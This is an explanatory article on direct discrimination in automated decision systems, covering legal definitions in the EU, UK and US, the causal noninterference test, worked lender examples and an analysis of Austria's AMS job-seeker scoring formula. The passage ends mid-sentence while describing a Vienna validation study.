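# Direct Discrimination in Automated Decision Systems: The Causal Definition and How to Test for It

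## Direct discrimination and automated decisions

Direct discrimination is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age that law or ethics forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. The law on direct discrimination developed around human decision-makers such as employers, landlords and bank clerks. Automated decision systems now handle much of their work. An automated decision system is software that turns data about a person into a decision, score, price or selection, with or without human approval.

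Suppose a lender uses software that approves loans only to men who earn at least €30,000 a year and women who earn at least €35,000. A man and a woman who both earn €32,000 get different decisions solely because of their sex, which is direct discrimination. Now suppose the lender requires everyone to earn €35,000. If 40% of the men who apply and 60% of the women earn less than that, the lender refuses a larger share of the women, even though the software does not use sex in its calculation. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, where a rule disadvantages a protected group without using the protected attribute. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) gives the example of a shop manager who sets a minimum height for all staff because the shelves are high. The rule excludes more women than men.

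You cannot distinguish direct from indirect discrimination by refusal rates alone. Suppose a lender approves women who earn over €35,000 and men who earn over €30,000, and 60% of each group earn enough to qualify. The approval rates are then equal, which researchers on algorithmic fairness call statistical parity, and many of them use it as a yardstick. But a woman earning €32,000 is still refused a loan that a man on the same income would get.

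### Association, cause and confounding

A difference in outcome rates between groups is an association, meaning that knowing someone's group helps predict their outcome. A factor is a cause if changing it alone changes the outcome. An association often differs from the causal effect because of confounding, where a third factor is related to both the group and the outcome.

A hypothetical bank has two branches. The one beside the hospital draws mostly nurses, most of them women, and refuses half of all applicants. The one at the harbour draws mostly men and refuses a fifth. Each branch refuses men and women at the same rate, and changing the sex on an application would not change the decision. But if 80% of women apply at the hospital branch and 80% of men at the harbour branch, the bank as a whole refuses 44% of women and 26% of men.

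*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with a single common cause, education. A hiring algorithm scores the vocabulary of application letters. If more education tends to weaken religious belief and widen vocabulary, religious applicants will score lower on average, even though their belief does not affect the score.

The usual remedy is to compare people in similar circumstances. At the bank, the gap disappears once an analyst looks at each branch separately. Fairness researchers use the term conditional statistical parity when groups receive equal average predictions or decisions among people who share the same legitimate features. This measure comes closer to answering the causal question but doesn't fully answer it, because an analyst can only compare people on recorded features and has to decide which features are legitimate. If bank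 staff had steered women towards the stricter branch, a comparison within branches would hide the discrimination.

### Three ways to get at a cause

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism as it is. At the lender, this means replacing "male" with "female" on a form, keeping the income the same and running the software again. With the split threshold, the decision changes for every income from €30,000 up to €35,000. With the common threshold, it never changes. The result can also depend on exactly what the intervention changes. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that ranks résumés for a software job, giving a large weight to years of programming experience and almost none to university subject. Changing the subject on the résumé barely affects the score, but changing the subject the person studied would affect it considerably, because a computer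 science student starts programming earlier and so has more experience to report. A person's sex likewise differs from the protected input, which is the value a system receives to represent it. Anyone with access to the form can change that value, but nobody can change an applicant's sex and observe how her life would have gone.

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who or what receives the change. A tester might prepare a thousand fictitious loan applications and toss a coin to fill in the sex on each. The coin toss is unrelated to income, branch or anything else on the form, so the "male" and "female" applications will be alike on average, even in respects the tester never thought of. If the refusal rates then differ by more than chance would produce, the entry for sex caused the difference. This result is an average, so a system that penalizes women in some occupations and favours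 them in others could show no difference overall.

Situation testing compares the treatment of people who differ in the protected attribute but are alike in other relevant respects. Traditionally, an organisation sends a man and a woman with the same stated income and story to the same landlord or bank and records the response each receives. An analyst can do something similar with a bank's records by finding the men most similar to a woman who was refused a loan and checking whether they were refused too. Both methods require someone to decide which characteristics are relevant, and any two real people will always differ in others.

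### What the law makes of the difference

EU law treats the split and the common threshold very differently. Weerts and colleagues explain that less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic is almost always unlawful, because the law allows very few justifications for it. Indirect discrimination is lawful if whoever uses the rule can show that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. In their example, a ride-hailing company might defend a face-recognition check that fails more often for some groups by arguing that no other feasible method keeps passengers safe.

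British law has the same structure as EU law and has stayed close to it. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that British law forbids direct discrimination even where the groups really differ in risk, ability or merit. The lender therefore could not defend its split threshold by proving that women in its area default more often. It also could not rely on good intentions, because motive is irrelevant to direct discrimination in Britain. There are statutory exceptions, including one that lets financial firms use age to price risk. For the common threshold, protecting repayment is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether €35,000 is an appropriate and reasonably necessary line, and whether another test would protect repayment as well while excluding fewer women.

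In Britain, both direct and indirect discrimination require a causal link. For direct discrimination, the link is between the protected characteristic and the worse treatment, and courts approach it by asking whether the person would have received the same decision but for that characteristic. For indirect discrimination, the link is between the rule and the disadvantage. The UK Supreme Court has said, in a passage that Sargeant and Magnusson quote, that "a correlation is not the same as a causal link". So a claimant who brings only a gap in refusal rates gives a court a reason to look further but has not yet shown which kind of discrimination it is.

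The nearest American categories are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm based on a forbidden motive such as race or sex, and disparate impact as disproportionate and unjustified harm from a seemingly neutral policy, regardless of intent. Many federal statutes have covered both.

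Since April 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing its support for disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 April, makes it US policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed all agencies to give enforcement a low priority and those overseeing lending and housing to review their pending cases. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) instructed its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations on recipients of federal money, and the Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. The Education Department followed in July with its rule for schools,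 according to ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to drop its regulation and leave the question to the courts (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, 2026).

Of the fields that matter to the imaginary lender, credit has gone furthest in dropping disparate-impact liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. According to the summary on the CFPB's page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" from the bureau's credit regulation and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organisation, and three other plaintiffs are suing to overturn it. They did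 not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The bureau therefore does not consider the lender's common threshold discriminatory, however many women it turns away, though the split threshold remains unlawful.

None of this has repealed a statute, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The employment title of the Civil Rights Act contains a disparate-impact provision, and in 2015 the Supreme Court read the Fair Housing Act as allowing such claims. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) tried to narrow the employment provision, arguing that it covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related.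 Djuric (2026) points out in *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional* that the opinion is not binding and cannot shield an employer from liability. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, a move NFHA (2026) welcomed.

The underlying dispute is whether the two prohibitions conflict. According to the executive order, disparate-impact liability pushes employers to monitor and balance their racial numbers, which is itself treatment by race. The argument has some merit, since an employer who scraps a test because too many of those who passed were white has acted on race. But the order also describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of guilt, which is hard to reconcile with the statute, which lets employers defend a practice as job-related and necessary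 to the business. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, builds her case on that defence in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She thinks any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and she points out that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

US federal agencies will now rarely act on a gap in rates between groups, so direct discrimination matters more to anyone testing software in the United States. Much depends on whether the tester can show that the protected attribute itself changed the decision.

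### Asking the same system twice

This is hard to show with a human manager. A woman the manager has turned down cannot come back as a man with the same history and ask again. Even if she could, the manager would remember the first meeting or suspect a test, and might decide differently on another day for reasons unrelated to sex. Asking managers for their reasons gives only their own account. Courts have still found ways to reach conclusions about human decisions, which Sargeant and Magnusson note can be more opaque than a computer's.

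With software, a tester can come close to the ideal comparison by submitting a form, changing one entry and submitting it again to the same version of the program. This is called a paired query. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, any difference between the two answers comes from the changed entry. If the output is partly random, the tester repeats both queries many times and compares the distributions of answers.

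Paired queries also work without knowledge of a system's internal workings. A typical lending system has a model that predicts how likely an applicant is to default, and a decision rule that refuses anyone above some level of risk. Sex can affect the decision through the model, if it takes sex as an input and predicts more defaults for women, or through the rule, if the lender tolerates less risk from women than from men. A paired query detects both effects. It can't be used when a system receives no entry for sex and relies on some other input that stands in for it, because there is no entry for sex to change.

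How much of this a tester can do depends on their access to the system. The best case is a published formula, such as the one for the score that Austria's employment service designed for job-seekers. Weerts and colleagues note that in a simple model like a linear regression, the weight on an input shows how much the output depends on it. The tester therefore doesn't need to run the model, and the result applies to every possible applicant.

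Often the formula is secret, but a tester can still submit details and see the result, as on an insurer's website that quotes prices. The tester can then send pairs of queries that differ only in the entry being tested. A different result within even one pair shows that the entry matters for some profiles, while identical results across a thousand pairs show only that it made no difference for those thousand profiles.

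Online advertising is harder to test because the service changes during the test. Advertisers alter their bids, other users come and go, and the system may learn from the tester's own visits, so the second query reaches a slightly different system from the first. A single pair of queries therefore proves little, and the tester needs many simulated users, each randomly assigned a value of the protected input.

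Analysts with the least access have only a file of past decisions, such as a bank's record of who applied for a loan and who got one, and cannot test the system on new cases. They have to search the file for people who look alike apart from the protected attribute. Anything the bank knew but did not record, such as a relative's promise to guarantee the loan, can make a difference with an ordinary explanation look like discrimination.

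## The causal definition: changing the protected input must not change the output

A paired query compares two runs of a system on a single application. To say that a whole system is free of direct discrimination, a tester needs a property that covers every application the system could receive. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018) wrote such a property as an equation in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, using tools from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory describes causes with structural equations.

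A structural equation states how a variable gets its value from its direct causes. It runs in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. If a score depends on income, changing the income changes the score, but overwriting the score leaves the income as it was. For a decision system, three equations are enough:

Xᵢₙ := X,  Aᵢₙ := A,  O := s(Xᵢₙ, Aᵢₙ)

X is a person's protected attribute, say sex, and Xᵢₙ is the protected input, the entry that represents X in the system. A is the person's other characteristics, such as income, and Aᵢₙ is the entries that represent them. The system is a function s that turns these entries into an output O. B is a given population, which determines how often each combination of X and A occurs. The causes of X and A are not part of the model.

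An intervention on the protected input deletes the first equation and puts a fixed value in its place, which Pearl writes as do(Xᵢₙ = x). The definition requires that for any two values x₁ and x₂ of the input, and for every output o,

Fr[O = o | do(Xᵢₙ = x₁), B] = Fr[O = o | do(Xᵢₙ = x₂), B]

where Fr is the frequency of the output in the population. In words: write "male" on everyone's form, run the system and count the approvals, then write "female" on everyone's form and count again. The counts must agree. If they agree in one population, the input has what Pearl calls causal irrelevance for the output there. Datta and colleagues ask for more, namely that the counts agree in every possible population.

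### A lender with two thresholds

Suppose a lender approves men from an income of €30,000 and women from €40,000, and that 100 men and 100 women apply.

| Income | Men | Women | If the form says "male" | If the form says "female" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €30,000 | 30 | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| €30,000 to under €40,000 | 20 | 30 | Approve | Refuse |
| €40,000 or more | 50 | 30 | Approve | Approve |

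With truthful forms, the lender approves 70% of the men and 30% of the women, a gap of 40 percentage points. If all 200 forms say "male" and the incomes stay the same, the lender approves 70 men and 60 women, or 65% of all applicants. If every form says "female", it approves 50 men and 30 women, or 40%. The direct effect of the entry is therefore 25 percentage points. The entry changes the decision only for the 50 people who earn between €30,000 and €40,000.

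If the lender moves everyone to the €40,000 threshold, it approves 40% of applicants whichever sex is entered on the forms, so the direct effect is zero. It still approves 50% of the men and only 30% of the women. That 20-point gap comes from the difference in incomes, and the definition does not count it as direct discrimination.

How much of the observed gap of 40 points would disappear if the lender stopped using sex depends on which single rule it adopted instead. A common threshold of €40,000 would leave a gap of 20 points, and one of €30,000 would leave a gap of 10. These gaps differ because the sex entry decides the outcome for 30 women and 20 men. The direct effect of 25 points is the average of those two numbers, so subtracting it from 40 and attributing the remaining 15 points to income would be a mistake.

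### Why the intervention is on the form and not on the person

Datta and colleagues deliberately built this model so that nobody can intervene on X, the person's actual sex or race. They think it is hard even to conceive of an intervention on someone's race, and it would change a great deal besides. The person would probably have had a different spouse, address and job, so the comparison would have little to do with the system under test. The input, however, has a definite place in a program. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017), compares an intervention to pausing a program in a debugger and overwriting one variable. Only what the program then computes from that variable can change.

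They illustrate the difference with a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who are thinking of joining a health survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's answer affects the survey's result only through that answer. Changing her genes could also change Byron's answer, because he may inherit the disease, so the effect on the result could be up to twice as large.

Changing a person's gender, along with everything it affects, can give a different test result from changing only the gender entry on a form. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine a car insurer that wants to charge aggressive drivers more but cannot observe aggressiveness. It can observe engine power, which in their example depends on both aggressiveness and gender. If the insurer uses engine power alone, 36% of drivers would have received a different decision had they been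 of the other gender and their engine power had changed accordingly. A second formula takes gender as an input and uses it to correct for gender's influence on engine power. Under that formula, no driver would have received a different decision had they been of the other gender, so it satisfies counterfactual fairness. But changing only the gender entry, while keeping engine power the same, can change the premium.

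So under the definition of Datta and colleagues, the formula that ignores gender passes and the one that corrects for it fails. A drawback is that a lender also passes if women's incomes are low only because employers underpay them. To count that as an effect of sex, an analyst would need a causal graph of how sex affects income and a judgement about which of its paths are objectionable. With the narrower definition, a tester can decide whether a system passes by examining the system, without a theory of how society produces incomes or engine sizes.

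The causal definition can also be tested when there are no data on a group. If no woman has ever applied to a bank, the bank has no approval rate for women, but someone can still change the entry to "female" on the men's applications and run them through the system.

### Why the definition covers every population

A system can use gender in every decision and still produce equal approval rates in a particular population. Teuber and Beckert give an example in which applicants ask for loans of 1 to 10 units, with all sizes equally common. The program grants one gender only loans of up to 5 units and the other only larger ones, so half of each group gets a loan. Half of all applicants would also get one if every form listed the same gender, whichever it was. Changing the gender on any application would reverse the decision, but the gains and losses cancel out, so gender is causally irrelevant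 in this population.

The offset depends on the mix of loans. If 80% of applicants wanted small loans, the program would approve 80% of applicants if every form had the first entry and 20% if every form had the second. The program therefore fails a definition that must hold for all populations.

An effect can also stay hidden when the people it would affect are absent from the population. A lender might refuse self-employed women over 70 and accept self-employed men of the same age. If no self-employed person over 70 applies, changing the applicants' recorded sex changes no decisions. Tschantz and colleagues use such a gap in a proof about databases. Their algorithm behaves differently only when two records both take a value that neither ever takes in the population at hand, so changing one record at a time never reveals the difference.

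"Every possible population" sounds like a condition that nobody could check. In fact it comes down to a simple condition on the function s, which computer scientists call noninterference:

s(x₁, a) = s(x₂, a) for all x₁, x₂ and a

Under the causal definition, a system does not directly discriminate if changing the protected input never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. This condition does not refer to populations. The idea comes from computer security, where a programmer wants to ensure that a secret, such as a stored password, cannot influence anything an outsider can see. Teuber and Beckert treat sex or race as the secret and the decision as what the outsider sees.

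Datta and colleagues prove that noninterference guarantees causal irrelevance in every population. If changing the entry alters nobody's output, it cannot alter the totals. The converse also holds, as they had shown in earlier work connecting information flow with causation. In a population where everyone has the same other inputs, for example an income of €35,000, a system without randomness approves either everyone or no one, and nobody with a different income can offset the result. If the counts agree in that population, the two entries must give the same output at €35,000. Repeating the argument for each income, and for every other combination of inputs, gives noninterference.

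Galles and Pearl described this robust kind of irrelevance in 1997. According to *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), they called an irrelevance stable if it holds under all probability distributions. An irrelevance that depends on offsetting effects is not stable, because it disappears when the mix of people changes.

A system can take the protected attribute as an input and still satisfy noninterference. The German government publishes a program that employers can use to calculate the wage tax they withhold. The program needs each employee's religious affiliation because Germany also levies a church tax. Teuber and Beckert wanted to know whether religion could also affect the wage tax, for example through a programming error. The program has about 1,500 lines of code and 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any whole number,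 so nobody could try all the combinations. They instead ran an automated tool called Joana on the code of the versions from 2015 to 2023 and established that religion has no influence on the wage tax. This result holds for every combination of inputs, including those that no real person has.

Equal outcome rates could not meet a demand this broad. Datta and colleagues adapt an impossibility result about privacy by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor to show that almost any system that approves some people and refuses others will have unequal rates in some subpopulation. For example, in a group made up of all 100 men and only the 70 women it refused, the lender with the common threshold of €40,000 approved half the men and none of the women. This group is contrived because it leaves out the women who were approved, but it is still a population. Anyone who requires equal rates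 must therefore specify the groups in which they should hold. The causal condition needs no such list, and the lender meets it even in the contrived group.

### When an observed gap measures the effect

Group rates sometimes show whether the protected input affects the output. Datta and colleagues prove that if the protected attribute is statistically independent of the other inputs, and each of its values occurs in the population, then the output is independent of the attribute if and only if the protected input is causally irrelevant. Their proof relies on a stronger result, that under these conditions the rate observed among women equals the rate the system would produce if "female" were entered on everyone's form.

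The two-threshold lender approves 30% of real women, but 40% of all applicants when every form is marked "female". The figures differ because the second includes men, who have higher incomes. Suppose instead that men and women had the same incomes, with 40% of each group earning €40,000 or more, 25% in the middle band and 35% below it. The lender would then approve 65% of the men and 40% of the women. These match the percentages from the two interventions, so the observed gap would equal the direct effect of 25 points.

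Real applicants rarely satisfy the condition. An experiment can satisfy it, apart from chance differences, by randomly assigning the protected input on each fictitious application. The difference in approval rates then estimates the direct effect.

The estimate holds only for the population of test applications. If all the fictitious applicants earn more than €40,000, the experiment will find no effect at the two-threshold lender, however many applications it includes. An experiment can also miss the effect in the program that splits small and large loans by gender. If loan amounts are spread evenly from 1 to 10, about 50% of applications will succeed with either gender entered, so the tester would detect the effect only by comparing the genders separately for small and large loans.

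Teuber and Beckert propose a measure, the fairness spread, that counts both gains and losses as positive so they can't offset each other. For each combination of the other inputs, it takes the largest difference in approval probability between any two values of the protected input, then averages these differences over the population. The program that splits loans by size has a spread of 1, the maximum, although its average effect is zero. For the two-threshold lender, the spread is 0.25, the same as the direct effect, because the entry "female" never raises anyone's approval probability. The measure still depends on who is in the population, so a profile that never occurs adds nothing to it.

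### Systems that involve chance

Some systems give different answers to the same application, perhaps because they select at random among borderline cases. Datta and colleagues add a variable R for the randomness inside the system, unrelated to anything about the applicants, and compare probabilities in place of single outputs. They also allow a margin. A system has ε-noninterference if, for all values x₁ and x₂ of the protected input, all other inputs a and every output o,

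Fr[s(x₁, a, R) = o] ≤ e^ε · Fr[s(x₂, a, R) = o]

The constant e is 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) sets the margin. When ε = 0, the factor e^ε is 1, so the two probabilities must be equal, because the inequality must also hold with x₁ and x₂ swapped. When ε = 0.1, one probability can be up to about 10% larger than the other.

Suppose a system refuses applicants who earn €35,000 with probability 20% if the form is marked "male" and 30% if it is marked "female". The refusal probabilities differ by a factor of 1.5, and the approval probabilities, 80% and 70%, differ by a factor of about 1.14. The inequality must hold for both outputs, so ε has to be at least the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

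If a system has ε-noninterference, the same margin holds for its overall rates in every population, because averaging probabilities that each stay within the factor gives a result that also stays within it. A margin can also be calculated for a given population from its overall rates. At the two-threshold lender, 60% of applicants are refused if every form says "female" and 35% if every form says "male". The refusal rates give a margin of ln(60/35), or about 0.54, and the approval rates give ln(65/40), or about 0.49. The larger value, 0.54, is ε for this population.

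That 0.54 applies only to these 200 people. In a population where everyone earns €35,000, the lender refuses everyone with one entry and no one with the other, so no finite ε covers the difference. A deterministic system either satisfies noninterference exactly or has no ε that holds for every population. If a lender quotes regulators a small ε for a deterministic scoring rule, that figure depends on its customers as well as the rule.

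Ratios also give rare outputs a lot of weight. If a system refuses 1% of applicants with one entry and 2% with the other, the factor is 2 and ε is about 0.69. The system scores worse on this measure than the two-threshold lender, even though its overall refusal rate changes by one percentage point and the lender's changes by 25. Datta and colleagues do not discuss what ε should be acceptable, and they state only the exact version of the condition for direct discrimination.

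The margin comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record in the database changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. This is ε-noninterference with a person's record in place of the protected input. Tschantz and colleagues point out that this factor limits what medical researchers call the risk ratio, the probability of an outcome with a treatment divided by its probability without the treatment. They also prove that limiting the effect of each record in every population is equivalent to differential privacy, while limiting it in only one population is a weaker condition.

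A similar ratio appears in US employment law. Under the 80 percent rule, a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact, an employer may have to explain itself if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Datta and colleagues translate this into a margin with e^(−ε) = 0.8, or ε of about 0.22. They apply it to observed rates, without any intervention. The lender with a common threshold fails the rule because its approval rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 60%, even though its direct effect is zero. The translation works only for approvals. An employer that accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another passes the 80 percent rule but rejects the second group five times as often, so a margin that also covered rejections would have to be far wider for this employer to pass.

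### Worse outcomes, exceptions and motive

The equation applies equally to all outputs. A program that prints "Dear Ms" on some letters and "Dear Mr" on others violates it, and so does the German tax program if the church tax is taken as the output. The equation also does not show who is worse off. A lender that demanded €40,000 of men and €30,000 of women would violate it in the same way as the lender in the example. To show that a difference is discrimination, someone has to choose which output matters and decide which of its values is worse. This is usually easy for loans, but it is harder for the program that gives one gender small loans and the other large ones, because who is worse off depends on what each applicant needs.

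The law also permits some differences that violate the equation. Datta and colleagues mention a gym that hires only women to attend its women's locker room, which US law can accept as a "bona fide occupational qualification". Software that applied this rule, or that priced risk by age as British law allows financial firms to do, would correctly test positive for a direct effect. A lawyer would then have to decide whether an exception covers it.

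Motive is harder to set aside, at least in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat someone worse "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that proof of a discriminatory motive is critical to disparate treatment, but that a difference in treatment can sometimes be enough to infer one. Datta and colleagues consider an employer who turns women away because of a bias he is unaware of. Sex causes the worse treatment, but he does not intend it. For software, they replace intent with cause, reasoning that machines arguably have no intentions and that nobody should be treated badly because of a protected attribute.

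This fits British law, which disregards motive, but for American law it is a proposal. Datta and colleagues suspected in 2018 that courts had seldom needed to decide whether unintended discrimination counts as disparate treatment, partly because unconscious bias is hard to prove and partly because plaintiffs could bring disparate-impact claims instead. Federal agencies have since largely abandoned disparate-impact claims, which gives plaintiffs more reason to argue that a proven effect of the protected input is enough to establish disparate treatment. The *Teamsters* passage offers some support, since it lets a court infer motive from the treatment itself.

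Finally, the definition concerns what a system does in general, which philosophers call type causation, while a lawsuit usually concerns one person. Of the 70 women the two-threshold lender refuses, 30 earn at least €30,000 and would have received the loan with "male" on the form. The other 40 earn less, and the lender would have refused them either way. The system discriminates directly against all 70, but a court that asks whether sex caused the refusal would have to answer yes for the first 30 and no for the other 40. Similarly, in US employment law, when an employer had both lawful and unlawful reasons for rejecting a plaintiff and would have done so anyway, the plaintiff can establish discrimination and still receive no damages.

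## Austria's job-seeker score: finding direct discrimination by reading the formula

A tester who has a system's formula can check the system for noninterference without running it. In 2018 Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), published a formula for AMAS (Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem), a program better known as the "AMS algorithm". The program estimated each job-seeker's chance of finding work, with sex as one of its inputs. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS wanted its advisers to see this estimate before they decided what support to offer, and hoped this would help it use its money more efficiently.

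In *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018), Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter describe the model their research firm built for AMS. For each job-seeker, the model estimates a short-term chance of at least 90 days in unsubsidised work within seven months, and a long-term chance of at least 180 days within two years. Job-seekers with a short-term chance above 66% go in the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% go in the low group, and everyone else goes in the middle group.

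AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud, sets out the support planned for each group. People in the high group would get brief, basic service and no long courses, because AMS thought these would keep them out of work longer. People in the middle group would get more intensive advice at AMS offices. People in the low group could choose between those offices and outside centres that offered at least twice as much attention. Advisers could overrule the program's rating.

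### The weight on being a woman

The published formula is a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. Each characteristic has a weight, or coefficient, which analysts fit to past cases. The program adds up the weights that apply to a person and turns the total, z, into a chance between 0 and 1:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a chance of 50%, and a higher total always gives a higher chance. The same weight changes the chance most when the chance is near 50%, and less near 0% or 100%.

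Everyone starts with 0.10, which gives a short-term chance of 52%. That is the estimate for the model's reference person, a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship and only compulsory schooling. He works in services, lives in a district with a favourable job market and has no care duties or health impairment. He has worked for most of the past four years and has not registered as unemployed in that time. The table gives the weight for each of the most legally sensitive personal characteristics, and the chance for someone who differs from him only in that characteristic.

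| Characteristic | Weight | Short-term chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |

A 27-year-old man who fits the description of the reference person has a total of 0.10, which gives him a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.10)), or 52%. A woman who differs from him only in sex has a total of 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04 and a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(0.04)), or 49%. As AMS pointed out to the ombud, the choice of reference person makes no difference. If the reference person were a woman, men would get a bonus of 0.14 and both chances would stay the same.

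Care duties lower the score only for women. If the 27-year-old man has a small child to look after, his chance remains 52%, while a woman's chance in the same position drops to 45%. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. It is easy to miss in the documentation because the equation gives care duties a plain weight of −0.15, and the restriction appears only two pages later, as a remark in brackets, "nur für Frauen" (only for women). The number of possible input combinations confirms the restriction. It would be 108,000 if care duties counted for both sexes, but Holl and colleagues give 81,000, which is the number left when men have no separate category for care duties.

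AMS told the ombud that in its data, care duties had affected women's employment but not men's. A tester who read only the line for sex would still underestimate the effect of sex, because changing a parent's entry from "male" to "female" lowers the total by 0.29, about twice the weight on sex alone.

### From a different score to a different group

Because a lower total always means a lower chance, the weight of −0.14 on sex affects the score whatever the other inputs are. If that weight were zero and sex appeared in no interaction, sex could not affect any score.

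However, an adviser would act mainly on the group, which changes only if the score crosses a boundary. The next table applies the formula to four work histories, all for people under 30 who otherwise match the reference person. An earlier spell of unemployment raises the score, perhaps because people in seasonal jobs tend to return to work quickly.

| Work history | Man | Woman without care duties | Woman with care duties |
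|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier spell, service job | 52% | 49% | 45% |
| One earlier short spell, service job | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| One earlier short spell, production job | 72% | 69% | 65% |
| Short spells in two earlier years, service job | 78% | 76% | 73% |

In the first row nobody reaches 66%, and in the last row everybody exceeds it, so sex changes the score but not the group. In the second row, the man is in the high group and both women miss it. In the third row, only the woman with care duties misses it. Among people without care duties, changing the entry for sex changes the group only when the man's chance would be between 66% and about 69%. For parents, the range extends to about 72%.

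The formula therefore fails noninterference for the group as well as the score. A tester who could only send paired queries might have missed this if they had tried only profiles like those in the first and last rows.

The difference between men's and women's actual results is much larger. Holl and colleagues report that 39% of men's cases and 21% of women's fell in the high group at the start of unemployment. This 18-percentage-point gap also reflects differences in occupation, work history and district.

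Reading a formula shows only how that formula works, and AMS had 96 models, one for each combination of two predictions, four client populations and twelve points in a spell of unemployment. Kayser-Bril (2019) noted in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that AMS had released just two. When the digital rights group epicenter.works asked for the weights in the long-term model, which determines who is rated low, AMS (2019) replied that documenting the remaining models would cost about €4,500.

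The weight on sex also varied between models. AMS told the ombud that long-term unemployed women received a bonus. The published regression was a simplified representation of the procedure AMS used, which sorted past cases into groups with the same characteristics. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMS never disclosed that procedure in full. The 2018 formula is therefore strong evidence that sex affected the scores, but it cannot show how much, or in which direction, sex changed a particular client's score.

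### Whether a lower score is worse

A lower score would not always leave a woman worse off. In the second row of the table, the woman without care duties falls short of the high group and would almost certainly be placed in the middle one. She would get more advice than the man, and AMS could offer her a long course that it would refuse him, so he has the stronger complaint if support is what matters. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues more generally that the model's biases would, in theory, bring more support to people at a disadvantage in the labour market.

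At the lower boundary, the answer depends on the kind of support. People rated low would get more counselling, but AMS intended most support to go to the middle group, as VOL.AT reports. According to AMS's letter to the ombud, some wage subsidies would rise as a person's long-term chance fell, but intensive training for skilled trades would require a favourable assessment from an adviser or an outside centre. A low score could therefore help a woman get a subsidised job but keep her from getting a training place.

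AMS acknowledged to the ombud that low scores might exclude people from some programmes. It called this a risk of indirect unequal treatment and argued that the law would permit it, partly because AMS kept special programmes and budgets for disadvantaged groups. Under the causal definition, however, the risk was one of direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify. If the entry for sex pushed a woman below 25% and she lost a training place as a result, the program would have used her sex to produce the worse outcome. Nobody outside AMS could check whether this would happen, because the weights in the long-term formula were not public.

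The formula shows that citizenship affects the score, but lawyers would have to decide whether the law forbids its use. AMS argued that citizenship is not a protected attribute in equal treatment law, which covers ethnic origin, and that three broad categories (Austria, the rest of the EU, other countries) do not reveal anyone's origin.

### A test on young people in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test the model's predictions independently on real job-seekers. They used a survey of 1,246 people aged 18 to 28 who had registered with AMS in Vienna in 2014, linked to official employment records. They kept the 678 who were under 25, rebuilt AMS's model for young adults from its published weights and checked its short-term predictions on 30% of this group, about 200 people. Austria guarantees training to people under 25, so AMS could not rate them low, and the model only had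 to separate the high group from the middle.

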